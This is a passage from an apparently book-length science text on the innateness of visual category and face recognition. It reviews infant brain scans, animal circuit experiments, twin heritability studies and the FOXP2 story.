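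*The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (Yan, Tung and colleagues, 2024), an EEG study, found a later start. It tested 45 babies between 3 and 15 months old, some of them more than once. In a test like the one Ossandón and colleagues gave to cataract patients, the babies saw about four grey pictures per second, with every fifth picture from the same category, such as faces.

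In babies aged three to four months, the researchers found no extra signal at the rate at which the faces appeared, although the babies' brains clearly responded to the stream of pictures. A signal for faces appeared at four to six months, and signals for limbs, corridors and written characters followed at six to eight months. A computer program that had learned the typical response to each category from other babies of the same age could tell when a baby was looking at faces in 64% of four- to six-month-olds and 93% of six- to eight-month-olds, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

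The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The younger half of the babies in the fMRI study included four- and five-month-olds, so a response that begins at around four months could produce both results. The fMRI study also used moving faces in colour on a plain background, which are easier to see than grey photographs shown for a quarter of a second. The fusiform face area is also small and lies on the underside of the brain, far from the electrodes.

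Yan and colleagues think they are unlikely to have missed a response in the youngest babies, because the same amount of data was enough to find one in older babies and adults. That argument would rule out a strong response but not a weak one.

The order in which the signals appeared fits both sides of the debate. Recordings from cameras on babies' heads suggest that faces make up about a quarter of what babies see in their first three months, and hands less than a tenth. So the signal for faces should appear first if babies learn categories from experience, but also if evolution prepared the brain for faces.

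### Comparing patterns instead of regions

A region can carry information about a category without responding more strongly to it. Representational similarity analysis looks for this information in the pattern of activity across a region. An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. Suppose a region has four voxels, and three pictures produce these responses:

| Picture | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 |
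|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Squirrel | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Towel | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The average response is 3 for every picture, so a test of overall strength would find no difference. But the region's response patterns for the cat and the squirrel are similar, with a correlation of 0.8. The pattern for the towel differs from both, with a correlation of −0.8 with the squirrel and −1 with the cat.

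These three correlations form a table of similarities, which researchers can compare with the table from another brain. Suppose the same pairs have correlations of 0.5, 0 and −0.1 in adults. The pairs come in the same order in both tables, so the tables have a rank correlation of 1 even though the numbers differ. This comparison works even if the brains differ in size and shape, because researchers don't need to match a baby's voxels to an adult's.

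Researchers can also compare a brain's table with one they write themselves. To test whether a region separates living from non-living things, they write a table in which all animals are similar to one another and different from everything else. The better this table matches the brain's table, the more strongly the region makes that distinction.

### Twelve categories at two months

O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues used this method in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026), by far the largest fMRI study of awake babies close to the same age. They scanned 130 two-month-olds in Dublin and got usable data from 101. About half of the babies returned at nine months, and 44 of them gave usable data. Seventeen adults served as a comparison.

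The babies saw three pictures from each of twelve categories: cats, crabs, birds, squirrels, rubber ducks, dishes, food, towels, fences, trees, shopping trolleys and supermarket shelves. Each picture grew to twice its size over three seconds to hold their attention, while nursery rhymes played. The researchers correlated the patterns from pairs of babies and averaged the results over thousands of pairs, to keep only what the babies had in common.

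| Measure | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with adults, early visual cortex | 0.788 | 0.792 | – |
| Match with adults, ventrotemporal cortex | 0.577 | 0.654 | – |
| Match with adults, lateral object region | 0.120 | 0.298 | – |
| Animate or inanimate, ventrotemporal cortex | 0.198 | 0.552 | 0.657 |
| Large or small objects, ventrotemporal cortex | 0.089 | 0.299 | 0.263 |

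At two months, the table of similarities in the ventrotemporal cortex already resembled the adult one. Different pictures from the same category produced similar patterns, even after the researchers controlled for the pictures' size, elongation, colour and compactness. The distinction between animate and inanimate things was weak at two months, but by nine months it was almost three times as strong and close to the adult level. Babies' looking behaviour does not reveal this distinction until about ten months. In every age group, the rubber duck produced patterns similar to those for animals, so the researchers counted it as an animal.

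Two-month-olds moved more in the scanner than nine-month-olds, which could have made their patterns look weaker. But the main results held when O'Doherty and colleagues compared smaller groups that had moved equally little.

The lateral object region, on the outer side of the brain towards the back, developed much later. In adults it responds more to whole objects than to scrambled ones. In two-month-olds, the tables from two halves of the group had almost nothing in common (a reliability of 0.032, compared with 0.957 in adults). The raw signal there was about as clean as in the early visual cortex, so poor scan quality probably doesn't explain the result. This region comes before the front of the ventrotemporal cortex in the usual order of visual processing, so it should have developed its categories first if the visual system matured step by step from simple features to whole objects.

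The researchers then gave the 36 pictures to three versions of AlexNet, the network that Baek and colleagues had tested for face units. One version had random connections, one was trained on labelled photographs and one was trained without labels. At both ages, the babies' patterns matched the trained networks better than the untrained one. The ventrotemporal cortex was most like the deep layers of the network, which are the most useful for telling objects apart. The two-month-old brain therefore uses features that a learner can pick up from images alone. Evolution could also have produced such features, so the result doesn't show that the babies learned them.

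These findings describe the average baby, because the correlations between pairs of two-month-olds were tiny and the structure appeared only after averaging. A baby's pattern at two months was no more like its own pattern at nine months than like another baby's. The stated margins of error are probably too narrow, because they come from resampling pairs of babies, and the same baby appears in many pairs. The researchers chose pictures that gave the clearest patterns in adults, so other pictures might produce a weaker match.

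O'Doherty and colleagues left out faces, because people probably have special mechanisms for them and earlier studies had already found responses to them in babies. The experiment therefore does not test whether face detection is innate. The result is more surprising for objects like shopping trolleys, because evolution cannot have prepared the brain for them. The brain must tell them from fences at two months using something more general, such as a set of features that work for most objects.

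The babies had also had nearly 500 waking hours to learn. O'Doherty and colleagues doubt that experience explains everything, because babies at this age still see blurred shapes and little colour. But Yan and colleagues blurred their own pictures to imitate a three-month-old's eyesight, and adults could still easily tell the categories apart. Poor eyesight would slow this kind of learning but not prevent it.

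### The timetable in monkeys

Researchers can scan the same monkeys repeatedly from the first weeks of life, far more often than parents would allow for their babies. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, scanned four macaques that grew up with their mothers and saw faces all day. Clear face patches appeared at 153, 199, 207 and 277 days and then stayed in the same places, whereas the retinotopic layout is present at birth.

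The regions that would become face patches already responded more to some images than to others before that. Monkeys under two months old would not look at still pictures, so the researchers showed them films. At about one month, these regions responded more to films of monkeys with prominent faces than to films of traffic and landscapes, but they responded about as much when the faces were pixelated. They later responded more to scrambled faces than to angular objects. Early on, they were therefore responding to something simpler than a face, perhaps rounded shapes.

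At around three months, these areas responded strongly to both faces and objects. They became selective for faces mainly because their response to objects declined, so development seems to have narrowed a broad response more than it built a new one.

Livingstone and colleagues also checked the pulvinar and the amygdala, two structures below the cortex that are responsible for early face detection according to some theories. Neither responded more strongly to faces than to other images at any age. The researchers did not report on the superior colliculus, where Morton and Johnson placed CONSPEC, so a face detector there could still guide the monkeys' early looking.

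Monkeys develop faster than humans, so 200 days in a monkey corresponds to roughly two years in a child. Human babies have face-selective responses much sooner than that. The human system may develop earlier, or the human studies may have detected the cruder stage. One month in a monkey corresponds to about four months in a baby, close to the age at which face responses first appear in human scans. Kosakowski and colleagues compared faces with hands, toys and landscapes, but not with pixelated or scrambled faces, so a region that merely preferred rounded shapes with some contrast inside them might have appeared face-selective.

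### Two readings of the same scans

Researchers who think that face regions are innate can argue that the findings leave little time for learning. The future face regions have their connections within weeks of birth, and some of these connections exist in the womb. The cortex may respond to face-like patterns within days, and the fusiform face area responds more to faces than to other things within months. On this view, the slow changes that follow occur as a system that evolved for faces matures, and experience only tunes it.

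In a 2024 review, Arcaro and Livingstone argue that the same evidence supports their view that face regions develop from a general-purpose layout. The future face regions are already linked to the centre of gaze, and in monkeys a broad preference for certain shapes narrows over months into a preference for faces. Their view better explains why monkeys that never saw faces lacked normal face patches. It explains the newborn EEG results less well, unless those results reflect signals from below the cortex or a response to top-heavy patterns.

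Livingstone and colleagues point out that the monkeys' early preference could come from an innate face template so crude that clocks and grapefruits also match it, or from a map of simple shapes that has nothing to do with faces. In the first case, evolution selected the preference because it picks out faces. In the second, the preference comes from the way any visual system forms its connections. The two explanations predict almost the same scans, so the monkey scans alone cannot show which is right.

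The retinotopic layout is not in dispute, and it works early in people too. In *Movies reveal the fine-grained organization of infant visual cortex*, Ellis, Yates and colleagues (2025) scanned babies and toddlers from five months of age as they watched films. Matching areas in the two halves of the brain responded almost identically, while dorsal and ventral areas responded differently from each other. The researchers could recover rough retinotopic maps from brain responses to the films alone. But babies can learn a great deal in five months, so the evidence that such maps exist at birth still comes mainly from monkeys.

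Babies born early could help to separate learning from maturation. A baby born two months early and scanned two months after its due date has had four months of seeing, while a full-term baby scanned at the same point has had two. The early baby should be ahead if experience builds the categories, but the two should be about equal if the categories depend on maturation. The Dublin sample included 29 babies who had been born early and spent time in intensive care, and O'Doherty and colleagues plan to make this comparison. Early birth can also harm the brain, so finding no advantage would be hard to interpret, but a clear advantage would be strong evidence for learning.

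## Recordings from animal circuits before experience

A scan can show that two parts of a baby's brain are connected, but not what caused the connection to form. In animals, researchers can record from individual neurons. They can also remove a molecule, silence some cells or raise the animal in the dark to see whether a circuit still develops.

### Building a brain without neurotransmitters

Matthijs Verhage and colleagues (2000) deleted the mouse gene for Munc18-1, a protein that neurons need to release neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. The mice still formed the usual brain layers, fibre pathways and synapses, so molecular guidance can lay out the brain's basic plan without synaptic transmission. The mice died at birth, so the experiment cannot show how precise their wiring would have become.

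Many of their neurons died too, once the brain had assembled, and Verhage and colleagues concluded that synapses need neurotransmitter release to survive. Later work suggests that the neurons died for another reason. *Dysregulation of Synaptic and Developmental Transcriptomic/Proteomic Profiles upon Depletion of MUNC18-1* (2022) found that neurons without the protein had abnormal amounts of hundreds of other proteins before they had working synapses. Few of these other proteins depend on neural activity.

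Sando, Bushong and colleagues (2017), in *Assembly of Excitatory Synapses in the Absence of Glutamatergic Neurotransmission*, stopped neurons in the mouse hippocampus from releasing glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter. Some neurons had smaller dendritic trees or made fewer contacts, but the neurons mostly connected to their usual partners, and their synapses looked normal.

### Practice before the eyes open

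Molecular cues guide axons from the retina to roughly the right part of the superior colliculus, and waves of spontaneous activity in the retina then sharpen the map. Synapses tend to strengthen when the cells on both sides fire together. As a wave crosses the retina, neighbouring cells fire at almost the same time and distant ones at different times, so neighbours come to share targets. Each eye produces its own waves, so inputs from the two eyes seldom fire together and gradually separate.

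In mice, retinal waves start a few days before birth and continue until the eyes open at about two weeks, according to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* (2025). During the first ten days after birth, they occur about once a minute and depend on the neurotransmitter acetylcholine. Researchers can disrupt these waves by removing part of an acetylcholine receptor.

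*Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* describes mice that lacked this part only in the retina. They still had small waves, which made neighbouring cells fire together but no longer coordinated distant ones. The map was normal in the part of the superior colliculus that receives input from one eye, but inputs from the two eyes failed to separate properly in the part that receives both. The pattern of firing therefore matters as well as the amount, which is why Feller (2009), in *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections*, argues that the waves instruct the wiring.

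Retinal waves may also prepare the brain to see movement. In the last days before a mouse's eyes open, these waves mimic scenery flowing past the animal as it runs forward. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow*, found that they refine how cells in the superior colliculus respond.

An ability that develops this way is innate because the mouse has not yet seen moving scenery, even though waves of activity have already trained its neurons. The ability also requires little genetic information, since rules for starting a wave and sending it in one direction can organise thousands of connections without the genome listing any of them.

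This kind of practice does not explain everything. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development of direction selectivity maps* (2022) reports that retinal cells that respond to horizontal motion had lost most of their preference for one direction in mutant mice without the acetylcholine-driven waves, but were normal in mice raised in the dark. The later waves in the mutant mice still flowed in the usual direction, so wave direction cannot explain the loss. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* (2024) reports that the layout of retinal cells that prefer lines at particular angles needed neither waves nor vision.

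### The visual cortex at first sight

Hubel and Wiesel found that in newborn monkeys that had never seen shapes, cells in the primary visual cortex already preferred lines at particular angles, and many responded to both eyes. Wiesel (1981), in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, describes a monkey whose eyelids the researchers kept closed for its first four weeks. Its cells responded briskly and preferred particular angles as usual, but few responded to both eyes. In monkeys whose eyes were both kept closed for many months, a considerable fraction of cells responded weakly or not at all.

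Closing one eye did more damage to that eye's connections than closing both. Wiesel concluded that cells lose their input from a closed eye mainly because the open eye's connections take over, rather than through disuse alone. A similar takeover might have happened in the monkeys raised without seeing faces, whose neurons came to respond to hands.

In Wiesel's view, innate mechanisms provide highly specific connections, and early vision maintains and completes them. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2025) gives vision a larger role. Each half of the visual cortex receives input from both eyes. Its responses to the eye on the opposite side of the head develop largely without vision, but its responses to the eye on the same side need vision to develop. Some cells that combine the two eyes' signals in more complex ways also need it. Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue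 that researchers missed this because they mostly measured which eye drove a cell more strongly, which doesn't predict how well the cell signals depth.

Vision is necessary for the brain's response to movement to develop, but seems to supply little of its content. Ferrets open their eyes about a month after birth. By then their cortical cells prefer certain angles, even in ferrets raised in the dark, but do not yet prefer one direction of movement. Roy, Christie and colleagues (2018) report in *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development of direction selectivity* that ferrets raised in the dark never develop this directional preference normally, and that about two weeks of darkness after the usual time of eye opening can permanently prevent it.

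When researchers showed anaesthetised ferrets patterns moving back and forth for three to six hours, many cortical cells began to prefer one direction. The patterns moved equally in both directions, so they could not have determined which direction a cell came to prefer. Before training, neighbouring cells already shared a faint bias that predicted their later preference. Training with movement in only one direction did not reverse cells that were biased the other way. Even activating cortical cells artificially, without any visual pattern, strengthened their preferences. Roy and colleagues conclude that experience mostly lets a prepared circuit finish developing and does not determine the result.

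Experience may have a greater effect during a brief earlier stage. *An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset of sensory experience* (2020) describes training ferrets with an irregular sequence of movements. In all four animals with no previous vision, cells became more selective for that sequence. In most of the eight animals with one to ten days of vision, cells did not become more selective for the sequence, but their ordinary preferences for direction grew stronger. Seeing too early can also be harmful. When Griswold and colleagues opened ferrets' eyes earlier than normal, cortical cells developed abnormal responses (*Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, 2025).

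These innate properties are very general. A cell that prefers vertical lines helps an animal to see a tree, a snake or a face.

### A memory network that starts out full

The hippocampus stores memories, so it might seem the part of the brain most likely to start out blank. One of its regions, CA3, contains neurons that excite one another. A memory there is thought to be a group of strongly interconnected neurons, so that activating some of them activates the rest.

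Vargas-Barroso, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental emergence of sparse and structured synaptic connectivity in the hippocampal CA3 memory circuit*, measured these connections in slices of mouse brain. They recorded from up to eight neurons at once, made one fire and checked which others responded. They tested 7,736 possible connections across three ages. Slicing cuts many axons, so the percentages below include only tests in which the neuron made to fire had a largely intact axon.

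| Age | Possible connections that existed | Inputs needed to make a neuron fire | Pairs of linked connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 days | 6.4% | About 7 | As common as in a random network |
| 18–25 days | 2.8% | About 15 | As common as in a random network |
| 45–50 days | 2.2% | About 25 | More common than in a random network |

The last column covers patterns such as two neurons that excite each other, or two that both excite a third. As the mice grew up, their CA3 neurons lost local axon branches while their dendrites kept growing. Individual connections also weakened. In about a tenth of connected pairs in the youngest mice, a short burst from one neuron could make the other fire, but this never happened in the older groups.

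The network therefore starts out dense and is later pruned. ISTA's *Do Memories Form on a Blank Slate?* (2026), an article from the institute where the researchers work, calls it a "full slate". But if the connections form at random, they give a mouse material for learning and contain no knowledge about places or events. The genome then only has to determine how likely two neurons are to connect and how that likelihood falls with distance, while the particular neurons that connect differ by chance from mouse to mouse.

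Some features of the young network were not random. Its axons spread in similar shapes from cell to cell, as one would expect from shared growth rules, and these shapes became more varied with age. The test for randomness also covered only small patterns among a few neurons, so it could have missed larger inherited structure.

Vargas-Barroso and colleagues suggest that experience produces the later structure, perhaps as the trace of stored memories. But they did not vary the animals' experience, so a built-in timetable could also explain that structure. Their simulation of 100,000 neurons gives some idea of how the changes affect memory storage. Losing connections lowered the number of memories the network could store, but spreading the remaining connections over longer distances nearly doubled it. Requiring two or three inputs, rather than one, to make a neuron fire also nearly doubled it.

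### Sequences without a story

Other recordings suggest that the hippocampus is partly organized before an experience. In 2011 George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa reported that neurons in resting mice fired in sequences resembling those that appeared later, when the mice ran along an unfamiliar track. The mice were adults, so earlier journeys could have shaped the sequences. The finding is also disputed. Delia Silva, Ting Feng and David Foster (2015) looked for such sequences in rats and found none before the animals had run the track.

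Usman Farooq and Dragoi (2019) followed young rats and found that sequences of this kind appeared in the third to fourth week of life. They later raised rats inside translucent spheres, without straight walls or corners. These rats still developed preconfigured sequences and could represent places on a straight track, but they had a smaller repertoire of sequences and were worse at distinguishing between tracks. Four days' experience of straight tracks largely reversed these problems.

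Tjitske van der Molen, Tal Sharf and colleagues (2025) found repeated firing sequences in human brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Organoids have no eyes, ears or body, so sensory experience cannot have produced the sequences. Slices of newborn mouse cortex also had these sequences, but flat cultures of separated neurons did not. This suggests that the three-dimensional arrangement of the tissue matters.

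These findings are consistent with the random connections in young CA3, because even a randomly wired network can fire in a repeatable order if some of its neurons are easier to excite than others. A ready-made firing sequence does not represent anything by itself, but a rat could learn a new route by linking places to it.

### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

If much of the cortex is general learning machinery, an area should be able to perform a different function when it receives different input. In the late 1980s Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested this by operating on newborn ferrets. On one side of the brain they removed the usual targets of axons from the eye and cut the input to the relay station for hearing. Axons from the eye grew into that relay station, which then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex.

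Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex responded to light. Many responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, as in the visual cortex, and together they formed a map of the visual field. Cells that responded to similar angles clustered, though less neatly than in normal visual cortex, and some of the connections still resembled those of auditory cortex.

In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could see with this tissue. They trained ferrets with one rewired hemisphere to go to one spout after a sound and to another after a light. During training, they showed the lights only to the normal hemisphere. When lights later appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect them, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets became blind on that side.

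Their vision through the rewired cortex was less sharp than normal. The tests used lights and striped patterns, so they cannot show whether the ferrets could recognise objects or other animals. The visual input was also highly structured, because neighbouring points in the eye send related signals. The auditory cortex did not need an inherited plan for vision, but it was not a uniform sheet that could become a perfect visual cortex.

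### Hunting and fleeing

Some older structures below the cortex have much more specific abilities. Zebrafish larvae start to hunt when they are about five days old. Julia Semmelhack and colleagues (2014) found that one small area that receives axons from the retina responds to moving dots about the size of the larvae's prey. Larvae hunted much less after the researchers destroyed this area with a laser. Paride Antinucci, Isaac Bianco and colleagues (2019) could start a hunt by activating single neurons in this part of the brain, even when no prey was present.

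Practice still improves hunting. Claire Oldfield and colleagues (2020) compared larvae that had fed on live prey with larvae raised on other food. The inexperienced larvae also hunted live prey, but the experienced ones started more hunts and caught more.

Mice have an innate response to danger from above. Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister (2013) showed laboratory mice a dark disc expanding overhead, like an approaching bird of prey. Most fled to a shelter or froze, often the first time they saw it. They responded far less to discs that were pale or did not expand. The mice had probably seen hands reach into their cages, but that would have taught them little about birds of prey.

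Dominic Evans, Tiago Branco and colleagues (2018) traced the escape to neurons in the superior colliculus, which excite a deeper region of the midbrain. The mouse runs when the combined signal there passes a threshold. When the researchers silenced the deeper region, mice froze instead of fleeing. These recordings and interventions connect a particular sight to a particular action, which nobody has done for a newborn looking at a face.

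### Face responses in the monkey superior colliculus

Morton and Johnson proposed that CONSPEC, their newborn face detector, lies in structures such as the superior colliculus, and neurons there prefer faces in adult monkeys. In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) recorded from 222 neurons in this structure in two macaques. They used 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit or vegetables, and man-made objects, and matched the categories for size, contrast and amount of fine detail. Sixty milliseconds after a picture appeared, about half the neurons distinguished between the categories, and almost all of these responded most to faces. By then, a computer program could use the neurons' activity to tell faces from other things with 80% accuracy. Face-selective areas in the temporal lobe usually need 80 to 100 milliseconds.

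When Yu and colleagues temporarily silenced the relay station that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex, neurons in the superior colliculus almost stopped responding to pictures of any kind. In primates the relay station has no known direct link to the superior colliculus, so the signals behind this fast response most likely pass through the primary visual cortex rather than coming straight from the eye. A simple simulation of that area, using only filters for lines and edges, could tell faces from other things about 80% of the time. The fast preference may therefore need only a suitable combination of simple features.

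In *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus*, Le, Le and colleagues (2020) showed two adult macaques simpler drawings, with facial features either in place or scattered at random. Neurons in the superior colliculus responded more strongly to the face-like drawings, whether the drawings were upright or upside down, and dark on light or light on dark. This is a poor match for human newborns, who prefer upright patterns with dark features. The monkeys had also been trained to tell these drawings apart, which could have affected the responses.

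Both experiments tested adults that had seen faces for years, so neither shows that the preference is innate. Yu and colleagues suggest only that a similar response, if it exists at birth, could explain why newborns look at faces. Because the adult neurons depend on visual cortex, they are weaker evidence for a detector that bypasses the cortex. Newborns could still have such a detector, because their superior colliculus might rely more on direct input from the eye and come under the control of the cortex later.

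### Old circuits and new ones

Across these animals, the best-documented innate responses to particular things are in evolutionarily older structures, while the cortex mostly starts with maps, simple feature detectors and ways of learning. Gorzek and Trachtenberg attribute this difference to evolution. Fish, amphibians and reptiles process much of the vision needed for orienting and escaping in the retina and the optic tectum, their equivalent of the superior colliculus. Mammals later evolved a six-layered cortex, which let them learn new combinations of features suited to their surroundings. Some theorists go further and propose that the cortex starts with no specific content at all.

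The division is not strict. In chicks that have never seen a face, the neurons that respond to face-like patterns are in the forebrain, not the midbrain. Older structures can also learn. Eric Knudsen fitted young barn owls with prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side, and over several weeks the owls' midbrain map of where sounds come from shifted to match.

The pattern may also partly reflect where researchers have looked. Hunting and fleeing are easy to trigger and measure, while an innate bias in the cortex might affect only what an animal learns months later. For faces, a more direct test would be to record from the superior colliculus and cortex of newborn monkeys that had never seen a face, and to silence each region in turn while measuring where the monkeys looked.

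## Twin studies, single genes and crosses between species

Researchers can't silence part of a child's brain to find out which abilities depend on it, but they can study existing genetic differences between people. Twin studies use these differences to estimate a skill's heritability, which people often mistake for a measure of how innate the skill is.

### How twins give a number

Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. Suppose that identical twins' scores on a memory test have a correlation of 0.6 and fraternal twins' scores a correlation of 0.4 (these numbers are invented). The standard model divides the variation in scores into a genetic part, h², a part due to the environment the twins share, c², and a remainder, e², which includes measurement error. It then assumes that

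identical twins' correlation = h² + c² = 0.6

fraternal twins' correlation = ½h² + c² = 0.4.

Subtracting one from the other leaves ½h² = 0.2, so the heritability is twice the difference between the correlations:

h² = 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4.

The shared environment accounts for another 0.2 of the variation, and the remainder is 0.4.

As *Genetic and neuronal basis for facial emotion perception in humans and macaques* (2024) explains, this method assumes that both kinds of twins share their environment to the same degree. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the formula may overestimate the influence of genes. The method also assumes that the effects of different genes simply add up.

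The formula can give impossible answers. *Genetic and Environmental Contributions to Facial Morphological Variation* (2016) applied it to distances between points on the face. For one distance, the correlation was 0.81 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, which made the genetic share about 105% and the shared environment's share about −24%. Such a result could come from chance, or from genes that have an effect only in combination, because identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few of them.

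### Having two eyes and learning to read

Having two eyes is innate, but its heritability is close to zero, because most people with fewer than two working eyes lost one through accident or disease. Eyes depend on many genes, but natural selection tends to remove harmful variants, so almost everyone has working versions of them.

Reading is a learned skill, but Eveline de Zeeuw and colleagues (2015) combined twin studies of primary-school children and estimated that it was 73% heritable. The genes involved could affect, for example, how well children hear speech sounds or how long they can concentrate.

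Teaching can raise heritability. Stefan Samuelsson and colleagues (2008) tested twins at the end of kindergarten and estimated that reading was 84% heritable in Australia, 68% in the United States and 33% in Scandinavia, where kindergartens taught much less reading. A year later, after all the children had had formal lessons, the figure was about 80% in all three places, because differences in teaching now explained less of the variation and genetic differences accounted for a larger share.

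### Twins and face recognition

In the Cambridge Face Memory Test, people learn six faces and then pick them out from 72 sets of three. Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues (2010) gave this test to 164 pairs of identical twins and 125 pairs of fraternal twins. Yovel, Wilmer and Duchaine (2014), in *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?*, report correlations of 0.70 for the identical twins and 0.29 for the fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.82, but the genetic share cannot exceed the identical twins' correlation. Genes probably account for most of that 0.70, and the shared environment for little or none.

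Face recognition is also unusually separate from other mental abilities. In the studies that Yovel and colleagues review, its average correlation with general intelligence was 0.01. Memory for words explained about 3% of the variation in face recognition, and memory for other images about 7%. Genes that affect one mental ability usually affect many, but *Genetic specificity of face recognition* (2015), a study of more than 2,000 twins, found that the genetic influences on face recognition were almost entirely unique to it.

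Some genetic variants therefore seem to affect how well people recognise faces without much effect on other abilities. A variant might do this by making a child slightly more interested in people, which could lead to years of extra practice with faces, rather than by building a face detector. McKone and colleagues also point out that studies of adults cannot show when in development genes have their effect, and so cannot show that a face system is present at birth.

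A twin study of babies comes closer to measuring face detection. *Infants' looking preferences for social versus non-social objects reflect genetic variation* (2023) tracked the eyes of 536 five-month-old twins as they looked at faces and other objects. How readily a baby first turned to a face had a heritability of 0.19, compared with 0.46 for how much it preferred faces over the whole trial. Some researchers think the first turn depends on subcortical structures. The lower figure isn't evidence against an innate detector there, because if every baby had the same detector, its heritability would be zero, like that of having two eyes. Noisy measurement would also lower the figure.

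### Twins in the scanner

Thad Polk and colleagues (2007) used fMRI to compare twins' brain responses. Identical twins had more similar patterns of activity than fraternal twins when they looked at faces and places, but not chairs or written words. In the University of Michigan's *Twins study shows genetic basis for face and place recognition*, Polk says evolution could plausibly have shaped the brain's response to faces and places, because recognising them is much older than reading and useful to many species.

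That earlier study had only 24 pairs of twins. Pinel, Lalanne and colleagues (2014) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Visual Word Form*. They scanned 16 identical and 13 fraternal pairs and measured how strongly each region responded, allowing for small differences in its position. In the left-hemisphere region that responds to written words, the strength of the response had a correlation of 0.82 between identical twins and 0.41 between fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 0.80. In the right fusiform face area, the correlations were 0.22 and −0.29, and neither was reliably different from zero.

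Pinel and colleagues also repeated Polk's analysis on their own data and got much the same result. However, they found that the folds of the cortex in this part of the brain were also more alike in identical twins, especially around the face regions. Polk's result could therefore reflect similar brain shape rather than similar responses to faces. But the new study's groups were very small, and putting its two face-area correlations into the formula would give a heritability of 102%, even though the identical twins hardly resembled each other on this measure.

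A study with a much larger sample helps to settle the dispute. Abbasi, Duncan and Rajimehr (2020), in *Genetic influence is linked to cortical morphology in category-selective areas*, analysed scans of 134 identical and 78 fraternal twin pairs. They found genetic influence on responses in parts of the fusiform face area and in another face region further back. The areas where brain structure was heritable mostly did not overlap with those where the response was heritable, so brain shape is unlikely to explain the result. But genetic influence was weaker across the face regions as a whole than across the regions for bodies or places. *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants* (2022) also found more similar face responses in identical twins, but it used the same collection of scans, so it adds little independent support.

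The brain's response to written words is heritable, which raises the same problem as the heritability of reading skill. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that genes influence a more basic property of the word region, its preference for the centre of gaze. Pinel and colleagues suggest that the region's connections to speech areas are inherited. In their data, the strength of one identical twin's response to written words correlated with the strength of the other twin's response to speech (0.52), but there was no such correlation in fraternal twins.

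Experience also shapes the word region. Park, Park and Polk (2012), in *Investigating Unique Environmental Contributions to the Neural Representation of Written Words*, scanned only identical twins, whose differences come mainly from their separate experiences. Brain responses differed more between the twins in a pair for words and word-like strings than for strings of consonants or invented letters.

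### Face blindness in families

People with developmental prosopagnosia, or face blindness, have severe lifelong difficulty recognising people by their faces, without any known brain injury. The usual estimate is that 2–3% of people have it, according to *A new approach to diagnosing and researching developmental prosopagnosia* (2022).

Bate, Murray and Bennetts (2024), in *Familial Transmission of Developmental Prosopagnosia*, tested five siblings aged 55 to 64. Three met the usual criteria for face blindness, and the other two had a milder form. Eight of the siblings' adult children took the face memory test, and two of them also scored very low. The researchers then tested 22-year-old identical twins from another family. One twin got an average score by memorising eyebrows, but both did badly on a version of the test with different faces. The siblings and twins all scored normally at recognising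 cars and bicycles.

Bate and colleagues also review earlier reports, including one of a family in which seven of 13 relatives across four generations struggled to recognise people they knew. The pattern of face blindness in some families could mean that a single gene causes it, but nobody has identified one. Researchers noticed these families because several members had the problem, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often relatives share it. The relatives also shared homes as well as genes. Upbringing alone is still a hard way to explain the cases, since people with face blindness have usually seen as many faces as anyone else.

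It is less clear how specific the condition is. *A new approach to diagnosing and researching developmental prosopagnosia* notes that people with face blindness often also have trouble with facial expressions, bodies, reading or objects. Even a mutation that affected only face recognition would not have to carry information about faces. It could disrupt something that face recognition depends on, as a blown fuse can stop a radio from playing.

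### How researchers changed their minds about FOXP2

FOXP2 is the best-known example of a gene that affects a complex human skill. About half of a British family known as KE have severe difficulty with speech and language. In 1990 the linguist Myrna Gopnik reported that they had trouble with grammatical rules, such as those for plurals and tenses, and newspapers wrote of a "grammar gene". But Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1995) found that the affected relatives also had trouble with mouth and face movements unrelated to speech, and on average scored lower on non-verbal intelligence tests than their unaffected relatives.

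In 2001 Cecilia Lai, Simon Fisher and colleagues found that the affected family members all had the same single-base change in FOXP2. The gene makes a protein that switches other genes on and off, and it is active in the lungs and gut as well as the brain. Many other animals also have the gene.

The next theory was that changes in FOXP2 had made human speech possible. In 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported that the human protein differs from the chimpanzee one at two positions, and that the gene seemed to have been under strong selection within the last 200,000 years. Later findings weakened both parts of this argument. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* (2016) notes that Neanderthals had the same two changes and that carnivores have one of them. Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues (2018) found that the apparent sign of recent selection disappeared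 when they studied a more diverse group of people.

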